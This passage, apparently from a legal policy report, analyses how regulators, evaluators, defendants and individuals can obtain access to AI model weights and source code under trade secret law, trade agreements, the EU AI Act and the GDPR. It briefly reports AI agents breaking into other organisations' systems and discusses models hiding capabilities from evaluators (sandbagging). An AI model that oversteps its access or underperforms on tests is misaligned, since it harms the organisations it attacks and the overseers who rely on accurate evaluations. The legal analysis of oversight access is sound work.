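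Developers reply that competitors read public documents too. According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its appeal over AB 2013 that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. This is a reasonable objection to publishing more, but not to the proposal for review by an official, who could read the full text in confidence. For an access seeker, the most useful part of the current clauses may be the duty to keep the unredacted version, because a court or regulator with the right power can ask for a document it knows exists.

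### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

A developer facing a foreign regulator may also cite a trade agreement. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from demanding access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country, or to an "algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. Canada could not, for example, make every American AI company hand over its source code before selling its software in Canada.

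The same article has an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Under a footnote, such disclosure does not harm the code's status as a trade secret. Because of the word "specific", it is somewhat unclear whether the exception allows a standing duty to submit every new model for inspection. An independent evaluator is not a regulatory body, so the exception would cover one only if it worked for the regulator.

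It is unclear whether the article covers weights. On an ordinary reading it does not, because programmers do not write the weights. A developer could argue that weights are an "algorithm", which the agreement defines as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. But the ban covers only algorithms expressed in source code, and weights are stored in a separate file. The developer's best argument is probably that the negotiators wanted to stop governments from extracting the valuable part of a program, which in a modern model is the weights.

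The narrow reading helps a regulator here, but it can hurt an access seeker whose statute or court order mentions only "source code".

The USMCA does not bind the EU or the UK, but Article 207 of their trade agreement with each other also bans governments from requiring the transfer of, or access to, source code. It makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting users' safety online. The US has become less supportive of such bans, and in 2023 it withdrew its support for one in negotiations at the World Trade Organization.

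### Evaluators and non-disclosure agreements

An independent evaluator cannot compel access, so it has to agree on terms with the developer, and the main contract is usually a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Whether the evaluator can publish its findings depends mostly on how the NDA defines confidential information. It can publish them if the definition covers only the weights, code and unpublished design details, but it needs the developer's permission if the definition covers "all results".

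Even a narrow definition may leave room for dispute, since the existence of a capability can itself be a trade secret. A sentence such as "the model can find this kind of software flaw without help" might reveal something a competitor would pay to know. An evaluator should therefore settle several points before it sees the model:

- Findings about danger are not confidential, even if the methods behind them are.
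- The developer may remove secrets from a draft within a fixed number of days, but may not block the rest.
- The evaluator may always state what access it had and what the developer refused.
- Nothing in the agreement stops a report to a regulator.

Breaking the agreement can be expensive. Under the statute on govinfo, an American court can stop a disclosure and award damages, plus up to twice that amount again if the breach was wilful and malicious. European courts can act before deciding who is right. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other intellectual property law gives their technology little protection.

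### How far whistleblower immunity reaches

American law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosure in a court filing under seal. Contractors and consultants count as employees under these rules, according to govinfo, so an evaluator's staff can be protected without being on the developer's payroll. The protection has several gaps.

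The immunity covers individuals against liability under trade secret law. The text does not mention the auditing organisation that employs them, or claims for breach of contract. The immunity applies to disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to the EU's AI Office or any other foreign regulator. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists or on a website, and it does not excuse anyone who got the material by breaking in.

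The requirement of a suspected violation of law leaves the most serious gap for AI safety. An evaluator might find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon after light fine-tuning, but a developer does not necessarily break any law by owning such a model. If the developer has publicly stated that the model cannot do this, the evaluator may have grounds to suspect a violation, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Evaluators would therefore benefit from comparing their findings with the developer's public statements. SB 53's own whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the most serious safety risks, but not outside evaluators.

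The European Union's trade secrets directive protects more disclosures. Courts must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" covers more than violations of law, and the exception applies to public disclosures as well as confidential reports. Another exception protects freedom of expression, including freedom of the press. Both exceptions are defences, so an evaluator may have to publish before knowing whether a court will accept them. The directive also does not change contract law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that act, gives stronger protection to people, including contractors, who learn of a breach through their work.

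### Defendants and other affected people

People harmed by a secret program usually have no contract with its developer and no power to inspect the program. They may have a court case, but American courts have differed on how much access that gives them.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The company that made COMPAS claimed that how it weighed different factors was a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without seeing how it was calculated. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the program, and that the score was not the deciding factor in his sentence. But the court required that judges receive a written warning with such scores, including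 a notice that the company had kept its method secret.

In the New Jersey murder case *State v. Pickett*, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. The developer had offered the defence a supervised look at the source code, but on terms the defence considered unworkable. In 2021, a state appeals court ordered access to the code and related development documents under a protective order, which limits who sees confidential material and what they may do with it. The court did not doubt that the code was valuable, but it held that the defendant, Corey Pickett, needed it to contest the program's reliability and that the order could protect the developer.

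Several differences between the cases help explain the results. Pickett had not yet stood trial, and the court had to decide whether evidence from a novel method was reliable enough for a jury to hear. Loomis had pleaded guilty, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Pickett's lawyers also asked for specific material and brought experts who explained why the defense needed it. Neither decision binds courts in other states, but the court that decided *Pickett* relied on it in 2023 in *State v. Arteaga*, when it ordered prosecutors to disclose information about a facial recognition search.

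*Loomis* is closer in subject matter to a request for weights, because the company withheld how its program weighed different factors, but *Pickett* offers the better argument for access. A defendant would need to show that the prosecution relies on the model, that the model's reliability is in dispute, and that an expert needs to run a particular test that black-box access does not allow. The request should name the weights, or the operations to run on them, as well as the source code.

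Outside criminal cases, how someone can obtain withheld information depends on their legal claim. An author can seek inspection in a copyright suit. In the EU, a person refused credit by an automated system can use data protection law to demand an explanation. Since the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company cannot refuse that demand simply by claiming trade secrecy.

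## How regulators obtain access to weights

A trade secret claim cannot defeat a valid order for access, so the main question is whether a regulator can issue one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to require developers of general-purpose AI models to provide access for evaluation, and its rules explicitly mention weights. The American and British governments have no comparable power and depend on agreements with developers. Even so, their testing institutes have been examining unreleased models since 2024, while the Commission does not appear to have ordered access to any model yet.

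### The steps before an order

The AI Office does this work within the Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as escalating from documents to evaluations to corrective measures, but the law allows the Office to skip some of these steps.

| Step | Does the AI Act require it? | What the Office gets |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | No | The developer's account of its testing and safeguards |
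| Information request (Article 91) | Only when the Office is checking compliance | Documents and written answers |
| Consultation of the AI Board | Yes | The member states' opinion |
| Access decision (Article 92) | Yes | A binding order with a deadline |
| Evaluation | It is the purpose of the order | Test results |
| Fine (Article 101) | No | A penalty, if the developer refuses |

An information request covers the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, plus anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. A developer could reasonably argue that weights are not included, because a separate article of the Act covers access to the model itself.

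The European Commission's online text of *Article 92* gives the Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if its information requests have not produced enough to tell. It may also investigate systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control of a model. This second ground covers only the most capable models, and the Office does not have to try information requests first. The Act particularly provides for investigations after a warning from its scientific panel, a group of outside experts, but the Office can investigate without one.

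A developer can therefore object that the Office should read its documents first. This objection is good under the first ground but weak under the second. The Office must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons in its request for access, so the developer will know which ground it is using.

The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The Office must consult it before an evaluation but does not need its consent.

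### What the Commission can order

The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 is much more specific than the AI Act itself. An access decision may cover:

- programming interfaces and the access that the developer's own staff have
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is interacting with it.

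The last item matches the tests that read or alter activations. The list does not name fine-tuning, but the regulation lets the Commission ask for whatever access a developer's employees have, and they can fine-tune its models. The decision can also set minimum speeds and volumes, so that a developer cannot nominally comply by providing a connection too slow for the evaluators to finish their tests.

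Under the regulation, access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the developer has to give access only to the elements "necessary" to achieve them. Neither rule requires the Commission to try black-box testing first, but proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and a court would ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked equally well.

If the Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe is hiding some of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, fine-tuning the model is a good way to find out. The decision could order the developer to let evaluators do this on the developer's servers, with the safety filters off and enough computing power for the planned tests. The developer would struggle to call that disproportionate. It would have a better case if the Office also demanded a copy of the weights, because the test does not need one. The regulation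 refers to "access to model weights" without saying whether that includes receiving a copy. The Office would probably need a specific reason to demand one, such as signs that the developer was interfering with the tests.

Each decision sets its own deadline for giving access, and the developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. The regulation gives developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but this minimum does not apply to giving access.

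The Office needs none of this to get the weights of an open model such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download. It might still need an order to see the training code or the systems on which the developer runs the model.

### Who does the testing

The European Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Other experts must either answer a public call, which may lead to a standing list, or win a contract under EU procurement rules. According to the Commission, most of the panel's members are academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms.

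Appointment as a Commission expert may be the most promising route to a closed model's weights for an independent evaluator with no other means of access. The difficulty is meeting the independence requirement. The Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission will need this degree of discretion because many of the people who know how to test these models learned by working with the companies that build them.

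The Commission must also check the expert's security arrangements before the appointment. A small research group that hopes to be chosen should probably put adequate security in place before it refines its test methods.

The developer may object in writing to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, if the expert's independence is in serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

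### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national regulators and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for their task, and must keep what they receive secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts, along with the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which continues to apply after their work ends.

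A developer can still reasonably fear a leak, since a legal duty will not stop a hacker. But the deletion rule and the "strictly necessary" test both give the Office a reason to leave the weights where they are.

Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed arrangements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. In principle, a Commission evaluation could therefore help a foreign regulator that lacks the power to conduct its own.

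If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer has the right to see the case against it, and the file may include documents from other companies. The implementing regulation therefore uses a procedure similar to an American protective order. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the full file, while the developer gets a version with other companies' secrets removed. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers. It can also ask companies to mark and justify their secrets, and may treat unmarked material as not secret. A developer that replies to the Office could therefore lose protection for any secrets it fails to mark.

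### What happens if a developer refuses

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentionally or negligently refusing access at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusals, which does not match the Act. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the refusal to impose a fine. Each new request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

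For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act does not give the Commission power to enter a developer's offices and take the weights. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties, which accumulate until a company complies, but its operative words authorise only fines. A very rich developer might decide to pay a fine rather than give access, but the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act.

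The Office has stronger powers over products. The amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, makes the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The Office can order access to such a system and demand explanations of it. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

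It is unclear whether the Office could use these powers to obtain a chatbot's weights. The text does not mention weights, though a file of weights is surely "data" in the ordinary sense. But the power to enter premises applies only within the EU, and American developers may keep the file elsewhere.

### The source-code power over high-risk systems

National regulators have a separate and much narrower power over high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or work as safety parts in lifts. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a regulator can see a system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and testing based on the developer's data and documents must have failed or proved insufficient. The Commission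 does not have to meet the second condition when it investigates the systemic risks of a general-purpose model.

Paragraph 13 of the article, which contains this power, does not mention weights. Annex VII of the Act lets notified bodies, the private organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale, see a trained model "including its relevant parameters" once they have exhausted other means. The drafters evidently named parameters when they meant to include them, which makes it harder to argue that "source code" covers weights, even though a modern system does little without them. A national regulator that needs weights might do better to rely on the general duty to show that a system complies, or to ask what the notified body saw.

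The source-code power has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed the requirements it is meant to check. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until then, a regulator would struggle to show that it needs the code to assess compliance. Systems already on sale when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For example, a company that sells a hiring program in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to show anyone its code under this article.

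The AI Office can use the same power against the systems that it supervises, and the same delay applies.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The Office prefers informal talks to orders and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The European Commission's FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these talks, known as technical compliance dialogues, "a first tool of choice". In them, the Office asks about a developer's risk assessments and suggests improvements. The dialogues began before the Office had any powers, and the FAQ says they may intensify now that it has them.

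The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to dozens of companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). They were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the title offers developers little reassurance because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring any request made under Article 91.

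OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

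By early December 2026 there was no public report of an access decision. One might exist, since Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish it. It would not be surprising if there were none, because the Office wants to know how the two companies contain and supervise their agents, and it can learn more about that from logs, procedures and interviews than from the weights. If the companies' answers are insufficient again, the Office will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation.

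A regulator may first have to settle whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) argues instead that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The Act's preamble partly supports both views. It excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is not yet clear how a court would treat a model that was supposed to stay inside the laboratory and then attacked another company.

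The law firm WSGR points out that developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Ordering a compliance check of one of those models before then would be premature, but ordering an investigation of systemic risk might not be, since that ground does not depend on a breach.

The Office is also small. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff for this kind of supervision by 2030. The amending law promises the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process, and it gives the Office many new AI systems to supervise. A unit of 36 could send out many questionnaires, but it could conduct weight-level evaluations of perhaps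 one or two models at a time, and would need outside experts to do them well.

People outside the Office can influence what it investigates. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. None of these gives the sender a right to an evaluation or to see the results. But a complaint that identifies a specific failure and the test that would confirm it could save a small team a lot of work.

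### The American and British agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, cannot order a developer to do anything. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement did not mention weights. The UK AI Security Institute works in much the same way and also has no legal power to compel access.

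Public evidence suggests that both institutes get more access than ordinary customers but do not get the weights. In 2025 Anthropic described giving them versions of its models with the safeguards removed, and access to its safety filters' scores. This lets them measure what a model can do without safeguards, but not read its activations or compute gradients. The UK institute's work on sandbagging went further, but it used models that the institute's own staff had trained, so it needed nobody's permission. Either institute may have deeper access under unpublished terms.

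President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 led to a formally voluntary framework for advanced models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that developers may not feel free to ignore it. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it gives the government access to weights, a special interface or only test results.

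It is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer that wanted to help the UK institute might have to refuse, and one that received an order from Brussels might face conflicting demands. In June, American export letters had already required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models. A foreign regulator negotiating with an American developer should ask whether the framework restricts what the developer can offer. The developer may not be allowed to answer, but a refusal would also be informative.

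In November 2026, CAISI had no head and was moving closer to the White House, according to the Hungarian edition of Euronews (*Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt*, 2026). An institute that depends on developers' trust can lose much of its usefulness when its leadership or policy changes, even if all its agreements stay in force.

### Whether to compel or to agree

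The argument for compelling access is that a developer has the most reason to refuse when its model has a serious problem. Voluntary agreements work well with careful companies that have little to hide, but may fail with those that regulators should worry about. Even careful companies sometimes refuse. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled during 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. This happened before August, while the Office could still only request access. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned about the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog".

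A regulator that can compel access can also choose how to test the model. Under an agreement, the developer can offer only a week with a chat interface, and an institute that wants future access has a reason not to complain. Through an access decision, the regulator can require access to gradients or activations, require a certain speed, and have the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are looking for.

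One argument for agreements is that they can give regulators access before release. That is the best time to test a dangerous model, but the AI Act's exemption for development may block an order at that stage. American and British testers have been working with unreleased models for two years. An agreement can also take effect within days, while a court challenge could delay an order for years.

Evaluators also need the developer to explain how the model runs, which version is which, and why a strange result might be a fault in the test setup. A developer ordered to give access can provide only what the order lists, and its lawyers will probably insist on that. Access to the weights also leaves out some of the developer's choices. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that the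 Act does not make them disclose those choices as decisions. A regulator might learn more about them from a frank conversation than from the weights.

Much of this disagreement is about whether developers would give as much access if nobody could force them. Experience with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, suggests that they would not. Christoph argues that platforms took that law more seriously once they saw the Commission open cases against X and others within months, even though none of those early cases produced a fine in the first year. If AI developers behave similarly, the AI Office's dialogues with them will go better because it can issue an order, but the effect will fade if it never does.

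That seems a good reason for the Office to issue at least one narrow access decision fairly soon. A request to record activations from one deployed model, on the developer's own servers, would be easy to defend as proportionate, and a small team could carry it out. A demand for a full copy of the newest model's weights would invite a lawsuit over the most difficult legal questions, and the Office would have to keep the weights secure if it won.

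## Personal data: what regulators and individuals can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets regulators inspect a company's computers and lets individuals find out what data the company holds about them. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. It clearly applies when a developer trains a language model on web pages about real people, or when a chatbot answers a question about one of them. Whether it also applies to the model's weights is disputed. If it does, regulators have a simple argument for access to the weights, but an independent evaluator needs its own legal justification just to receive them.

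### Whether weights contain personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the clearest argument that model weights do not contain personal data. A typical language model splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the numbers that make one fragment likely to follow another. In some contexts "ller" follows "Mü", and in others "he" does, forming "Mühe", the German word for effort. In Hamburg's view, these numbers describe language, not a woman called Mia Müller. They differ from the IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers that EU judges have treated as personal data, because each of those exists to identify a particular person or thing.

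Researchers have nevertheless made models repeat personal details from their training data. HmbBfDI replies that a match may be a coincidence, and that EU law considers only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. Extracting data from a model takes expertise and may be illegal in Germany, and checking the result requires access to the training data. The paper concludes that people cannot demand access, correction or erasure for the model itself, but keep those rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

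The argument about effort is weaker when people ask about their own data. Someone who wants to know whether a model has memorised their phone number doesn't need the training data, because they already know the number. If the model completes their name with the right ten digits, and the chatbot hasn't searched the web, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The argument about fragments is too broad, because any digital file consists of pieces that mean nothing alone.

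The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected Hamburg's general rule five months later. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Under the opinion, some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, and authorities must decide the rest case by case. The opinion does not bind courts, but the Board expects national authorities to take "utmost account" of it, so relying on the Hamburg paper is risky for a developer.

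*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position. It treats memorisation as processing that needs a legal justification even if nobody ever extracts the data, but argues that the harm grows as the data becomes easier to reach or moves into a new context. This seems sensible, but it leaves open what a developer must do for someone whose details are in a model but have never appeared in its output.

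### The Board's test and the evidence a developer must keep

For the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of each of two events is insignificant:

1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by statistical inference.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

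A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data, so one memorised home address can be enough to fail the test. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given cost, time and current technology, and what would happen if unauthorised people obtained the model. A model that only employees can use may therefore pass more easily than one that anyone can download.

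A filter that removes phone numbers from a chatbot's answers helps protect personal data from people who query the chatbot, but not from people who have the weights, because they can run the model without the filter. A developer therefore cannot use black-box tests alone to prove that a model is anonymous.

The developer has to supply the proof. The EDPB lists documents that an authority should ideally find:

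- any assessment of the risks to people's privacy, or the reasons for not making one
- advice from the company's data protection officer
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, for each source of training data, with web addresses
- the measures taken at later stages of the model's life
- evidence that the model resists attack, including the ratio of training data to parameters, the test results, and who ran the tests, when and how
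- what the developer told the companies that use the model, and the people whose data it used, about the remaining risks.

If an authority still cannot confirm that the measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer therefore gains little by withholding evidence. The list is also useful to anyone drafting a complaint, since it names documents the authority can ask for.

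### Identifiable to whom

A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, complicated the matter. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

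The Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the SRB could identify those people, so it should have told them who would receive their comments.

The Deloitte ruling probably helps an evaluator who receives weights less than it might seem to, even if the evaluator has no interest in anyone's identity. Deloitte held comments without names, whereas a model that has memorised a name and address can produce both. An evaluator with the weights and the skill to attack them is better placed to extract such data than almost anyone outside the developer. An evaluator that promised not to try could not test for memorisation. The promise also might not be enough, because the Court's examples of means of identification that do not count are those that the law prohibits or that are impossible in practice.

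In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Lawmakers are still negotiating that part of the Digital Omnibus, though the AI part took effect in July 2026. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the change, arguing that the legal test should be whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed it. IAPP reports their view that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

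The member states' governments, which meet as the Council of the EU, sided with the privacy regulators. The Council presidency's note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) warned that whether data counts as personal would come to depend on each company's capabilities and internal arrangements, which would make supervision much more complex. This worry is realistic for AI, because a developer could forbid its staff to run extraction tests and then argue that the company cannot identify anyone from the weights.

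The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects one in February 2027. Until the Parliament and the Council agree, the current definition and the Board's test apply.

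### California's definition

Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended California's consumer privacy law to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. A Californian can therefore rely on what a system can output, without having to argue about whether its tokens count as personal information.

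The definition gives people fewer rights than it may appear to. The law excludes most information that is lawfully and publicly available, which probably includes much of what models learn from the web. Consumers can ask a business for the specific pieces of information it has collected about them, but not for the system that contains that information, and the business does not have to reveal trade secrets in its reply. The California Privacy Protection Agency can audit companies and subpoena records and other items, but the law does not mention weights, so the agency might have to defend a demand for them in court.

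The US has no general federal privacy law, so a person in a state without a privacy statute may have no comparable right.

### What a data protection authority can order

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every national authority the power to:

- order a company to provide any information the authority needs
- carry out a data protection audit
- obtain access to all personal data, and to all information necessary for its tasks
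- enter the company's premises and gain access to its data processing equipment.

Although the article does not name weights, the authority can demand them as personal data if they contain any. If the developer disputes that they do, the weights may still be information that the authority needs to decide the question.

A data protection authority can examine a model even if its developer claims that the model is anonymous and so outside the GDPR, because the authority has to decide whether that claim is true. The developer is also subject to the authority's supervision because it used personal data to train the model, whatever the weights contain.

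Deciding the point may require tests. In its opinion, the Board asks authorities to assess the developer's evidence but does not instruct them to attack the model. It also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot revealed no phone numbers in 10,000 attempts, and a complainant then sends the authority screenshots of their own number. The report covers queries through the filtered product, but not direct extraction or whatever method the complainant found. To resolve the conflict, someone has to run the model with the filters off and measure how likely it is to produce that number.

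That test needs the model's output probabilities, not a copy of the weights. An authority has to use its powers proportionately, so a sensible first step is to order the developer to run the test on its own servers while officials watch. The authority could justify deeper access if the developer refused, the results did not fit the complaint, or the suspected attack depended on gradients.

For a regulator that wants weight-level access, Article 58 of the GDPR has some advantages over the AI Act. It applies to models of any size, including a hospital's risk score, and the authority does not have to consult the AI Board first. The maximum fine for refusing access is also higher, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Officials owe a duty of professional secrecy during and after their time in office, so trade secrets are no reason for the developer to refuse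 access.

However, authorities can use these powers only for data protection. An authority could examine how much information about patients a model retains, but could not use Article 58 to find out whether the model can help design a weapon. An authority can enter premises only in its own country and must follow national procedure, which may require a court's permission. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally leads the investigation. For many American technology companies that country is Ireland, whose authority asked the Board for its opinion.

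A data protection authority can also restrict a service until the developer answers its questions, which reduces its need for the weights. Italy's authority did this to ChatGPT for about a month in 2023.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The UK regulator can demand information, inspect a company's systems and, with a warrant, enter premises. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets it require a company to commission a report from an approved expert. An independent evaluator with the right skills could gain access to a company's systems this way, though the report would have to concern data protection.

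### A copy of one's data

Article 15 of the GDPR gives individuals two rights that are easy to confuse.

| | Copy of one's data | Explanation of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A company processes the person's data | A fully automated decision significantly affects the person |
| What the company owes | The data, in a form the person can understand | The procedure and principles it applied to the person's data |
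| What an AI developer might provide | Account records, stored conversations, passages from the training data, results of a memorisation test | Which facts counted, and how a different fact would have changed the result |

A person's right to a copy of their personal data covers the data, and not necessarily the file that contains it. A set of weights would not work as a copy because the person could not understand it, and because it may contain details about many other people, whose rights a copy must not harm.

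The developer's duty regarding data memorised in the model is less clear. In Hamburg's view, it has none. Under the Board's approach, the right could reach such data, but KC and colleagues point out that a model need not hold it as a separate record that someone can look up, correct or delete. The most practical answer is probably for the developer to test the model by prompting it with the person's name and other details, then report what it produces.

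A company that cannot tell which data belongs to the person asking may decline the request, unless that person supplies enough information to identify it. Someone who has seen a chatbot reveal their address should send the prompt, the answer, the date and the name of the model, because a general request such as "Send me everything your model knows about me" is much easier to refuse.

Developers may gain more grounds to refuse requests. A June 2026 note from the Council of the EU presidency lists new criteria for when a request is excessive. Some governments wanted companies to be able to refuse a request if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was excessive or abusive, but the presidency thought this would weaken people's rights. In the UK, companies already have to make only a reasonable and proportionate search, and a developer could argue that running thousands of prompts for one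 person goes beyond that.

### The €10 phone contract

The leading case on the second right began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK in the judgment. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

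The agency told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more, and lost. When CK tried to enforce the judgment, Vienna's city council decided that the agency had already disclosed enough, so she sued again.

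The second court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert wanted it to disclose the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

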